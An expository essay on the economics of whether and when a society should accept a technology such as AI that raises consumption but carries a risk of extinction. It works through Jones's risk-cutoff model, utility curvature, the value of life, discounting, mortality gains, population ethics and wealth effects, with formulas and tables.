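# Collective decisions about technologies that could cause catastrophe: wealth, bounded utility and timing

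## The decision and the tools for analysing it

Some technologies could make people much richer but might also kill everyone. Economists have studied this problem with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, most of all in recent years, artificial intelligence in mind. They treat the decision as a gamble that a whole society takes together. In the simplest version, society chooses once whether to accept the technology. If it refuses, life goes on as before. If it accepts, everyone dies with probability p, and with probability 1 − p everyone's consumption (the goods and services a person uses in a year) rises to some multiple of its present level. The problem is to find the largest p that society should accept.

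Nobody knows p or the size of the gain well. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. As for the gain, US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles incomes about every 35 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would speed up this growth. Economists therefore take both p and the gain as given and work out which combinations are worth accepting. The answer depends on how much better a rich life is than an ordinary one, and how much better an ordinary life is than none.

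### Expected utility and curvature

Utility is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for the person who lives it. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a year of life is worth 6 units today and would be worth 8 with the technology, and suppose being dead counts as 0. If p is 10 percent, accepting gives 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which beats 6. If p is 25 percent, accepting gives exactly 6 and the two options tie. That break-even probability is the risk cutoff, p*:

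p* = 1 − (utility of life now) / (utility of life with the technology)

The arithmetic is trivial once the 6 and the 8 are in hand. Most of the economics goes into justifying them.

The same sum of money does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where marginal utility is the value of one more dollar of consumption. The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. In the standard formula, marginal utility is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. An extra dollar is therefore worth ten times as much to someone who consumes $10,000 a year as to someone who consumes $100,000 if γ = 1, a hundred times as much if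 γ = 2, and a thousand times as much if γ = 3.

The standard formula has the name CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here ū is a constant, discussed below. γ also measures aversion to risk, which is what the name refers to. Someone offered a coin toss that doubles their consumption on heads and cuts it on tails will accept a cut of up to a half if γ = 1, a third if γ = 2, and about 24 percent if γ = 3. These fractions are the same for poor and rich people, which is what "constant relative" means. This assumption makes the formula convenient, but real people need not behave that way.

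When γ is above 1, utility is also bounded above. The term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) is then negative and rises towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never passes it. Utility is not bounded below, because the same term falls without limit as consumption falls towards zero. When γ is 1 or less, enough consumption can raise utility above any level.

### The zero point at death

For a gamble over money alone, ū makes no difference. It adds the same amount to every outcome and drops out of the comparison. Once death is among the outcomes that is no longer true. Sherwin Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, set out the logic. Let a(c) be the utility of being alive with consumption c, let M be the utility of being dead, and let s be the chance of survival. Expected utility is then

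s·a(c) + (1 − s)·M

Subtracting M, the utility of death, from the utilities of both life and death does not change how gambles are ranked. Expected utility becomes s·u(c), where s is the probability of survival and u(c) = a(c) − M is the difference in utility between being alive and being dead. Economists can therefore set the utility of death to zero without claiming anything about what death is like, because only the difference between the two utilities matters.

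Once the utility of death is set at zero, however, the economist cannot choose the level of u freely. If γ = 2 and ū is left out, the formula becomes u(c) = −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption and so implies that everyone alive would be better off dead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds a positive ū for this reason. The constant determines how much better than death a given life is, and when γ is above 1 it is also the upper limit on utility. Economists cannot infer its size from gambles over income, so they have to estimate it from choices in which people trade money against the risk of dying.

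### What a year of life is worth

Those choices yield a figure that governments call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses that $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person in his calibration is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

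In terms of the utility function, this ratio is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

where u′(c) is marginal utility. The numerator is the utility lost when a person loses a year. Dividing by u′(c) converts it into dollars, and dividing by c converts the dollars into years of consumption. If utility were simply proportional to consumption, v would be 1 and a year of life would be worth just what the person consumed in it. Curvature pushes v higher, because the first dollars a person spends are worth far more to them than the last.

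Jones's inputs are now somewhat old, but the ratio has hardly changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Consumption per person that year was $61,285, according to official US data in FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2026). Spread over 40 years, the official value is $355,000 a year, or 5.8 times consumption. The ratio is sensitive to combining figures from different years. Jones's 2025 paper uses the round $10 million with consumption of $56,000, which gives a ratio of about 4.5.

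Given v and γ, we can calculate ū. If consumption is measured in units of today's American average, then c = 1 today, and a v of 6 requires ū = 6 when γ = 1, ū = 7 when γ = 2 and ū = 6.5 when γ = 3. In all three cases present utility is 6 times the marginal value of consumption, which is the 6 used in the earlier example. Reaching the 8 in that example would require γ = 1 and a technology that multiplied consumption by about 7.4. With γ = 2, utility could not exceed 7 however much consumption grew. This is why Jones's 2024 risk cutoffs for AI depend so heavily on the curvature γ.

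For small trades, γ hardly matters. If v is 6, consuming 1 percent more raises the utility of a year by a sixth of 1 percent. (Rosen uses the inverse of v, which is the elasticity of utility with respect to consumption.) A person with this v would accept a one-time risk of death of about 1 in 600 for a permanent 1 percent rise in consumption, whatever their γ. When the gain is large, the curvature of utility, which γ measures, matters most. Since v depends on c, the value a society places on survival can change as it grows richer, which economists call a wealth effect.

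With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility is negative below a seventh of average American consumption, so the formula ranks any life poorer than that as worse than death. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, which places average consumption there well below this threshold. This result is not evidence about the value of those lives, because the formula's constants come from the choices of people in a rich country and it becomes unreliable at incomes far below theirs.

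### Risk over time, the planner and discounting

The probability p describes dangers that come all at once. For dangers that continue as long as the technology is in use, economists use a hazard rate, δ, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. In an example from Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. In general, the chance of surviving T years at a yearly hazard δ is e^(−δT). Jones uses δ both for a yearly rate and for a risk run once, so readers of his papers need to check which he means.

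To move from one person to a society, economists imagine a social planner who chooses for everyone by maximising a stated measure of welfare, usually the sum of everyone's utility. In the simple gamble, a planner for eight billion people then arrives at the same cutoff as a planner for eight, because the gains and the deaths both grow in proportion to the population. The planner is a benchmark, and actual developers of a technology may choose quite differently. In the two-player race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models, the planner counts the loss from catastrophe once for each player, but the size of that loss does not affect a player's choice between leading and following.

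A catastrophe that kills everyone together is a common risk, while car accidents and heart attacks are independent risks, which strike people separately. The planner in Jones's model adds up people's utilities and is therefore indifferent between the certain death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance that everybody dies, since each person faces the same odds of dying either way. Jones says that many people would not treat the two alike, and that their view could lead to more caution.

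The planner must also weigh the future against the present. A discount rate ρ reduces the weight on utility t years away to e^(−ρt). A constant stream of utility that lasts forever is then worth 1/ρ years of it today, which is 50 years at 2 percent and 25 years at 4 percent. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, describes 2 to 4 percent as roughly in line with American and British practice. It notes that longtermists, who give the far future close to full weight, would generally choose less than 1 percent. Part of such a rate may be pure time preference, or caring less about something only because it happens later. Rosen shows that mortality, a separate factor, works in the same direction, since people discount years they may not live to see. In the one-time gamble ρ multiplies both options equally and cancels, but it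 matters when the benefits and the dangers arrive at different times.

### Whether, when and how much to spend on safety

Discussions of dangerous technology often treat three choices as one: whether to accept the technology, when to accept it, and how much to spend on making it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) separates the first two with the example of a patient who has severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, while the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that accumulates. The patient can sensibly decide to have the operation but wait for a more skilful surgeon rather than have it this month.

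The earlier numbers illustrate this. At a discount rate of 2 percent, refusing the technology forever is worth 6 × 50 = 300 units. Accepting it now at a 10 percent risk is worth 7.2 × 50 = 360, so the technology passes the test for acceptance. But suppose five years of safety work would reduce the risk to 2 percent. Waiting means five more years at 6 instead of 8, but the total rises to about 383. The society should therefore wait five years and then accept the technology. A risk below the cutoff justifies immediate use only if the sole alternative is never using the technology.

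Comparing development of a technology with never developing it also requires care, because refusal may not be safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that a growing literature assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, stopping development leaves people exposed to it, while further development might protect them. Bostrom makes the same point about individual mortality with his example of heart disease, which can kill a patient who goes untreated.

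The choice of timing depends on the kind of hazard. Gan distinguishes state hazard, which accrues each month that a system of a given capability operates, from step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a more capable system. Spreading the same advances over more months leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds to the state hazard. Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn how to lower either hazard. Benefits and dangers may also arrive at different times. Jones argues in his 2026 essay that tasks which resist automation will slow the economic gains from AI, while a single damaged link in a chain of systems can do great harm.

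Analyses of safety spending start from the assumption that the technology will be developed. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes this about AI and works out how much to invest in reducing its risks. In the running example, cutting the risk at launch from 10 to 9 percent adds 0.01 × 8 × 50 = 4 units of expected utility. A measure that achieves this cut is therefore worthwhile if the consumption given up to pay for it, valued at its marginal utility, is worth less than 4 units, whether or not a 9 percent risk is tolerable.

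The society's choices depend on how much control it has over events. If rivals or outside inventors determine when the technology becomes available, the society cannot hasten or delay its arrival. It may still be able to refuse the technology. If it cannot, its only remaining choice is how much to spend on safety.

### Where the question came from

Economists developed these tools for much smaller risks. Rosen traces the economics of safety to work by Thomas Schelling in 1968 and Ezra Mishan in 1971, when environmental concerns and the growth of medicine had created a practical need to value lower death rates. Economists then asked what an ordinary person would pay for a slightly better chance of surviving the year. Rosen connected one-period models of that choice with models of a whole life. Robert Hall and Charles Jones used similar reasoning in 2007 to explain why societies spend a larger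 share of their income on health as they grow richer, and in 2016 Jones applied it to growth theory in a model where new technologies can cause deaths. Meanwhile, environmental economists had been building models of catastrophes whose probability depends on something a planner controls, work that Gan traces to 1976. Martin Weitzman's 2009 theorem on climate change drew attention to very unlikely, very large losses.

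Jones brought the question to AI in a 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton seminar series, and published the analysis in *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Growiec and Prettner (2025) have since compared a wider range of scenarios, from abundance to extinction, by their effect on total welfare. Some newer work questions this measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes as indispensable both Jones's model and one by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best, but it objects that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life after advanced AI good. Bostrom and Gan keep the measure but study different decisions. Bostrom works out launch dates, and Gan studies a regulator who, before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, must promise to limit both monthly danger and delay.

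## How an upper limit on utility caps the risk worth taking

Suppose that the utility of a year of life can never exceed some level ū, and that being dead counts as zero. A society whose members now have utility u(c) considers a technology with a one-time probability p of killing everyone. If the technology works, a year of life can be worth at most ū, so accepting is worth at most (1 − p) × ū. Refusing is worth u(c). Accepting can therefore raise expected utility only if

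p < 1 − u(c)/ū

Under this condition, the largest acceptable risk depends only on how close present life already comes to the best possible life, whether the technology would multiply consumption by ten, by a million or without limit.

On the American figures from the previous section, present utility is 6 and the upper limit is 7 when γ = 2. No gain in consumption then justifies a risk above 1/7, or 14.3 percent. When γ = 3 the limit is 6.5, and the largest acceptable risk is 1/13, or 7.7 percent. CRRA utility gives a general formula. The distance from present utility to the limit is c^(1−γ)/(γ−1), while present utility itself equals v × c^(1−γ), where v is the value of a year of life. Dividing the distance by the limit gives

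1 − u(c)/ū = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v)

A high v means that people already have a lot to lose, and a high γ means that they have little left to gain.

In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord analyzes the same trade without assuming a particular utility function. Let V be the value of the whole future without the technology, and suppose the technology multiplies utility at every future date by k. If the chance of survival is s, accepting the technology is worth s × k × V, which exceeds V whenever s is greater than 1/k. This holds for any discount rate, population path or later extinction risk included in V, because these factors cancel as long as the technology leaves them unchanged.

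Ord finds it quite believable that some technologies could make life ten times better, but a little disconcerting that such a life would be worth a 90 percent chance of extinction. If γ = 2 and v = 6, k cannot exceed 7/6, so no amount of consumption could make life even 20 percent better than the average American's. Someone who rejects the 90 percent gamble may therefore do so because they doubt that life could be ten times better. Ord too treats the cutoff as an upper limit on acceptable risk, since there may be a safer way to get the same technology.

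Whether utility has an upper limit at all is a separate question, with its own arguments on each side.

### A one-time risk when the economy is growing anyway

The condition above assumes that consumption stays constant if society rejects the technology. In the model that Jones uses for his risk cutoffs, consumption grows either way. The planner either adopts the technology permanently or never uses it. If the planner adopts it, everyone dies immediately with probability p. If they survive, consumption grows faster from then on, and people may also live longer.

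Welfare, U, is the discounted sum of the utilities of everyone alive in every future year, and the risk cutoff has the same form as before, p* = 1 − U(without)/U(with). To calculate U, let ρ be the discount rate, b the birth rate, m the death rate from ordinary causes and g the growth rate of consumption per person. With present consumption set at 1 and γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

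U = ū/(ρ − b + m) − [1/(γ−1)] × 1/(ρ − b + m + (γ−1)g)

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the upper limit from now on. The second term is the shortfall from that limit, which is smaller when consumption grows faster. ρ − b + m acts as an effective discount rate. Births lower it because they add people to the future, and deaths raise it because they remove people.

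The most extreme case is a singularity, which in this model means that consumption becomes infinite as soon as society adopts the technology. The shortfall then disappears. If the technology leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff is

p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/(ρ − b + m))

where g₀ is the growth rate without the technology. The first factor is the limit derived above. The second is always below 1 when the economy is growing, because a society that refuses will still get richer and will reach much of the same gain later.

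Jones sets v at 6, ρ − b at 1 percent, ordinary growth at 2 percent and mortality at 1 percent a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. The effective discount rate is then 2 percent. With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/(1 + 6) = 1/7 and the second is 1/(1 + 0.02/0.02) = 1/2. The cutoff is their product, 1/14, or about 7.1 percent.

The totals behind this figure show how little faster growth can add. A future spent entirely at the upper limit is worth 7/0.02 = 350. With ordinary growth, the future is worth 350 − 1/0.04 = 325, already 93 percent of the maximum. Growth of 10 percent a year raises it to about 342. A planner would accept a risk of 4.9 percent to move from 325 to 342, and 7.1 percent to move from 325 to 350. This is why Jones remarks in the SIEPR article that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity".

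The table gives all of Jones's cutoffs for this calibration. In the columns with halved mortality, the technology also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

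The cutoff for infinite consumption falls when v, γ or ordinary growth rises. It rises with the discount rate and with mortality, since both reduce the weight on later years, when a society that refused the technology would have become rich anyway. Rich and poor societies have different cutoffs because v depends on consumption.

### How far away the limit is

When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Any survival chance above zero then gives the gamble infinite expected utility, while refusing it has only finite value, so the planner accepts any risk short of certain death. Jones calls this implication unappealing and notes that a large economic literature also concentrates on γ above 1. Rejecting lower values because of this implication means choosing γ partly by what it implies about extinction, so someone who doubts the choice would want independent evidence on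 γ.

A γ just above 1 gives nearly the same answer, even though utility then has an upper limit. At γ = 1.01 the limit is 106, compared with a present utility of 6. Consumption would have to double a hundred times, to about 10^30 times its present level, for utility to rise halfway to that limit. At γ = 2 one doubling is enough, and at γ = 3 one doubling takes utility three quarters of the way. The cutoffs in the table are low because the limit is close to the utility of present American life, and almost any gamble would be worth taking if the limit were far higher.

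*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that people's measured γ is around 1.5. At that value, the formula for infinite consumption gives a cutoff of 1/4 × 2/3, or about 17 percent, more than twice the cutoff at γ = 2.

Estimates of γ come from ordinary decisions, such as how people spread consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also use CRRA utility in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but they warn that the same parameter then determines humanity's willingness to accept existential risk. They call this application uncharted territory and ask readers to treat their results with caution. Their warning applies especially to the upper limit. Two utility functions can imply the same choices at today's consumption levels and still have very different limits, because nobody has yet made choices at a thousand times present consumption.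 CRRA utility fixes the limit only by assuming that marginal utility keeps falling at the same proportional rate however high consumption rises.

The limit on utility might also change. In his summary of Jones's paper, Houlden relays Philip Trammell's point that a person with infinite wealth could live better today than a thousand years ago, because today's medicines, foods and electronics did not exist then. A model could represent this by letting ū rise as new products appear. If γ = 2 and the technology raises ū by a fifth, from 7 to 8.4, the best future is worth 420 instead of 350, and the cutoff for infinite consumption rises from 7.1 to 22.6 percent. Ordinary research also creates new products, so a fair comparison would raise ū somewhat for the future without the technology too. Still, a modest change in the limit affects the cutoff more than going from 10 percent growth to infinite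 consumption does.

### Gains in years of life

The limit applies to the utility of a single year and doesn't restrict how many years people live, so longer lives can justify much more risk than Jones otherwise finds worth taking at γ = 2 and 3. If a technology that raises growth to 10 percent also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent for γ = 2 and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent for γ = 3.

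Most of this increase comes from lower mortality rather than faster growth. At γ = 2, the future without the technology is worth 325 units. Raising growth to 10 percent adds about 17 units, while halving mortality with growth still at 2 percent adds about 113, because the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and every later year counts for more. With halved mortality alone, the cutoff is 25.8 percent at γ = 2 and 25.4 percent at γ = 3. If consumption never changed, the cutoff would be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, for any γ.

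Jones explains the difference by saying that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. A person who faces a yearly death rate m from ordinary causes and a yearly hazard δ from the technology survives T years with probability e^(−(m+δ)T). Only the sum of the two rates matters, both to that person and to a planner who is indifferent between common and independent risks. A percentage point less risk from cancer therefore offsets a percentage point more risk from the technology, however rich the person is. Extra consumption, however, adds very little to a rich person's utility. The summary of Jones's lecture at Markus' Academy describes the choice as "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

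Other dangers to the whole society affect the cutoff in the same way as ordinary mortality. Houlden notes that a constant yearly risk of extinction from other sources acts like a higher discount rate. Suppose that the effective discount rate of 2 percent already includes a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent from, say, engineered pathogens, and that the new technology removes this hazard. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff rises from 7.1 to 11.8 percent. Removing the hazard thus adds about two thirds as much to the cutoff as infinite consumption does alone. Ord's cancellation fails here because it requires that the decision leave later extinction risk unchanged.

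Even so, a positive discount rate limits what longer life can be worth, so the risk worth taking is still capped. Suppose the technology abolished ordinary death and delivered infinite consumption. With ρ − b at 1 percent and γ = 2, the future would be worth 7/0.01 = 700, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/700, or about 54 percent.

Jones's comparison also assumes that, without the technology, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent but mortality stays at 1 percent forever. Ordinary medical progress would lower the cutoff for longer life, much as ordinary growth halved the cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2. If medicine would halve mortality in 50 years without the technology, the cutoff for halving it now falls from 25 percent to about 16 percent, holding utility per year constant. The exception is strongest for a technology that offers health gains that slower, safer research could not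 achieve.

### Low discounting and the 90 percent cutoffs

A planner who discounts less puts more weight on distant generations, and so is more cautious about risking extinction for gains in consumption. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which reduces the effective discount rate at unchanged mortality from 2 to 0.55 percent. The cutoff for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at γ = 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as the effective rate does.

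The cutoff falls because of ordinary growth, as Houlden explains. Future generations will be richer than the present one even without the technology, so a planner who gives them more weight sees less need for it. At an effective rate of 0.55 percent, a future with 2 percent growth is already worth 97 percent of the maximum when γ = 2. If ordinary growth were zero, the second factor in Jones's formula would equal 1 at every discount rate and the cutoff would stay at 1/7, in line with Ord's result. Jones attributes the fall to the infinity of futures at risk, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the same futures would also benefit from the technology.

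If the technology also halves mortality, low discounting has the opposite effect. The effective discount rate is −0.45 + 0.5 = 0.05 percent with the technology and 0.55 percent without it. A constant stream of utility is worth eleven times as much at the lower rate, so the cutoff is about 1 − 1/11, or 91 percent. Jones obtains 91.2 percent for γ = 2 and 91.0 percent for γ = 3. Planners who would refuse a 4 percent risk for infinite consumption alone would accept a 90 percent risk if the technology also cut yearly mortality by half a percentage point.

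If the effective rate with the technology falls to zero, the value of accepting becomes infinite while the value of refusing stays finite. The planner then accepts any risk short of certain extinction, as when utility from consumption is unlimited. An upper limit on the utility of a year does not prevent this, because the total number of years people live has no limit.

### Longer lives or more people

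The extra years in this calculation go partly to people who live longer and partly to people who would otherwise never exist. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If mortality is half a percentage point lower, the population after 100 years is about 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been. After 500 years it is 12 times as large, and after 1,000 years it is 148 times as large. At low discount rates, these distant populations account for most of the sum.

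Jones anticipates the objection and answers it with a different example. In a world where N people are born each year, live for a fixed number of years LE and have constant utility u(c), undiscounted welfare each year is (1 − p) × N × LE × u(c). Doubling LE doubles welfare, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. He concludes that population growth is not important. The example does show that the cutoff can stay large without population growth, but it falls from about 91 to 50 percent. The example also changes who benefits, because the same number of people are born each year with or without the technology and the entire gain comes from their longer lives.

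The cutoffs of 25 to 30 percent do not depend on valuing additional people either. If utility is constant at u, a single person who discounts their own future at 1 percent a year and faces a yearly death rate of 1 percent values their remaining life at u/0.02. Halving the death rate raises this value to u/0.015, so the person would accept up to a 25 percent risk of immediate death in exchange. This matches the social result because the person's discount rate takes the place of ρ − b in the formula.

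Houlden describes a later version of Jones's model in which the planner discounts the lives of future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own future years at another. Longtermists can then set the social rate near zero without assuming that individuals are equally patient about their own old age. If individuals discount at 1 percent and life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff is again about 25 percent. In a 2025 presentation, Jones reports that this holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. The reason, by Ord's argument, is that the social rate cancels if the technology multiplies the value of every lifetime by the same factor and doesn't change the number of births. The 90 percent cutoffs therefore require both that people discount their own later years very little and that the population compounds.

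The following table isolates the effect of halving mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent, with utility per year held constant.

| Whose additional years the planner counts | Discounting | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with births rising in step with the population | ρ − b = 1% | 25% |
| Everyone's, with births rising in step with the population | ρ − b = −0.45% | 91% |
| Those of people who exist or would be born anyway | Own future at 1% | 25% |
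| Those of people who exist or would be born anyway | None | 50% |
| Nobody's, because only average utility in each year counts | Any | 0% |

The last row follows from a measure that economists commonly use, the average utility of the people alive at each moment, added up over time. Ord's result about improvements in the quality of life holds for this measure as well as for total utility, but the two measures value longer lives differently. If each year of life is equally good, a society in which everyone lives to 200 has the same average utility in any year as one in which everyone lives to 100. A planner who uses the average would therefore see no benefit in halving mortality and would return to the low cutoffs for consumption. This is a weak reason for caution, because the measure leaves out the value of a longer life, which nearly everyone wants.

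Houlden attributes the strong effect of population growth to total utilitarianism, under which an additional person adds as much to welfare in a crowded world as in an empty one. His summary also mentions an old problem with this view, which is that a planner who maximises expected total welfare will always accept a 50-50 gamble between extinction and slightly more than double the present total. After ten such gambles, the chance that anyone survives is 1 in 1,024.

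harsimony pursues this difficulty by changing the model. A technology that can double lifespans and deliver infinite consumption could presumably affect births too, so harsimony replaces b − m with a single rate of population growth, n. For infinite consumption, the risk cutoff then rises in a straight line with n and reaches 100 percent when n equals the discount rate. With population growth rising from 1 to 2 percent, the cutoff is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original model. A society that applied this rule at each of several dangerous technologies would almost certainly destroy itself in the end.

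harsimony then gives population the same diminishing value that consumption already has. Using the logarithm of population reduces the cutoff from 52 to 36 percent. Using a CRRA formula for population, which can have an upper limit, reduces it to 8 percent.

The logarithmic version gives the present population the same value as extinction, so only population growth counts. This happens because harsimony sets the starting population at 1 to simplify the algebra, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The justification given is that adding a constant to a utility function changes nothing, but it does change the result once extinction counts as zero, for the same reason that ū matters in the utility of consumption.

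Suppose utility per person stays constant, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the technology raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent. Adding up everyone's utility gives a cutoff of 50 percent. Using the logarithm of population with a starting population of 1 also gives 50 percent, so the curvature makes no difference in that case. With a starting population of eight billion, the cutoff is 1.4 percent. The logarithm of zero people is minus infinity, so a planner who took the formula literally would refuse any risk of extinction.

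The CRRA version avoids the problem by using today's population. harsimony finds that the lowest acceptable chance of survival then stays at 92 percent however fast the population grows. Additional people add almost nothing to welfare, and the highest acceptable risk, 8 percent, is close to what consumption alone would justify.

These changes show that very high cutoffs depend on valuing additional people without limit. But the changes are a poor test of the cutoffs for longer life, because n combines births and deaths. In a world of eight billion, a planner with sharply diminishing returns to population has almost as little reason to keep someone alive as to add a new person, and would place very little value on a cure for cancer. Someone can reject the case for additional births and still care a great deal about the survival of people already alive. For that person, a technology that halved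 mortality could justify a risk of 25 percent if they discount their own future at 1 percent a year, and up to 50 percent if they do not discount it.

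## How tolerance for catastrophic risk changes with wealth

The cutoffs so far describe a society that consumes as much as Americans do today. If γ is 1 or higher, a richer society should accept less risk for the same percentage gain in consumption, and a poorer society should accept more. This is consistent with CRRA utility, which keeps aversion to risk the same at every level of wealth only for gambles in which people stand to gain or lose a percentage of their consumption. A risk of death is different because someone who dies loses everything, however much they had.

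### Gambles over dollars, percentages and lives

Economists use two measures of risk aversion, which Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed independently in the 1960s. Absolute risk aversion measures dislike of gambles over fixed amounts of money, and relative risk aversion measures dislike of gambles over percentages of wealth (Yaari, *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*). Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, relative risk aversion is γ at every level of consumption c, while absolute risk aversion is γ/c, which falls as people get richer.

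Suppose γ = 2 and a coin toss pays $10,000 on heads. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year would accept a loss of up to $5,000 on tails, and someone who consumes $200,000 would accept a loss of up to about $9,100. But if heads doubled each person's consumption instead, both would accept losing up to a third of their current consumption on tails.

If tails instead means death, the utility of that outcome is zero for both people, however much they consume. Martin and Pindyck (2020) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that death in this kind of model is equivalent to a fall in consumption to the fixed, low level at which utility is zero. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, that level is a seventh of average American consumption. Death is then as bad as losing 71 percent of consumption for someone at half the American average, 86 percent for someone at the average, and almost 99 percent for someone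 at ten times the average. Under constant relative risk aversion, people's attitude to percentage gambles doesn't change with wealth, and they will accept a smaller chance of losing 99 percent than of losing 71 percent. Tolerance for the risk of death therefore falls as wealth rises in this example.

Arrow hypothesised that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth and that relative risk aversion rises. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* gives his reasons. If absolute risk aversion rose with wealth, people would put less money into risky assets as they became richer, which seems wrong. But if a person's wealth and the size of a gamble grew together, Arrow expected the person to become less willing to take the gamble, so richer investors would hold a smaller share of their wealth in risky assets. CRRA utility has falling absolute risk aversion, as Arrow hypothesised, but its relative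 risk aversion is constant.

### The exchange rate between risk and consumption

Suppose a technology raises everyone's consumption by a small fraction x and kills everyone with probability p. Society breaks even when

(1 − p) × u(c + xc) = u(c)

For small x, utility after the gain is approximately u(c) + u′(c)·c·x. Ignoring the tiny product of p and x, the break-even risk is

p = x × u′(c)c/u(c) = x/v(c)

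The acceptable risk per unit of proportional gain is therefore 1/v(c). If v doubles, the acceptable risk halves.

To see how v changes with consumption, take the CRRA formula. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so u′(c)c equals c^(1−γ). Dividing u(c) by this gives

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

If c is consumption relative to today's American average and v is 6 at c = 1, this becomes 6 + log c under log utility, 7c − 1 for γ = 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 for γ = 3. As Jones observes, v rises slowly in the log case, linearly when γ = 2, and roughly with the square of consumption when γ = 3. A society twice as rich as the United States would have a v of 6.7 under log utility, 13 for γ = 2, or 25.5 for γ = 3. At ten times today's American consumption, which the country would reach after about 115 years of 2 percent growth, the corresponding values would be 8.3, 69 and about 650.

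If γ = 2, Americans who would now accept a 1 in 600 risk of death for 1 percent more consumption would accept only a 1 in 6,900 risk when they are ten times richer.

### A chance to double consumption

For larger gains, the cutoff requires the full formula, which is 1 − u(c)/u(2c) for a doubling. The table below gives the largest chance of extinction that a society should accept to double everyone's consumption permanently, assuming consumption stays constant if society refuses. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published results. Every row uses v = 6 at today's American average.

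| Curvature γ | Half the American average | American average | Ten times the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| 1 (log utility) | 11.6% | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 5.9% | 0.06% |

The rows differ by a factor of about two at the American average and about 350 at ten times that average, even though all four utility functions put the same value on a year of life today.

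When γ = 2, raising consumption from the American average to ten times that level increases the utility people would lose by dying from 6 to 6.9, or 15 percent. But the utility they would gain by doubling their consumption falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The richer society refuses the gamble mainly because more consumption would do so little for its members, not because their lives are much better than American lives today.

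Under log utility, doubling consumption always adds 0.69 to utility, however rich people are. Tolerance for risk falls as people get richer only because they have more to lose, and it falls very slowly. Consumption would have to rise about 800-fold to halve the cutoff of 10.4 percent. With γ = 2, a rise of a little less than twofold would halve the cutoff. When γ = 0.5, each doubling adds more utility than the one before, and these gains grow faster than the utility at stake, so richer societies accept more risk.

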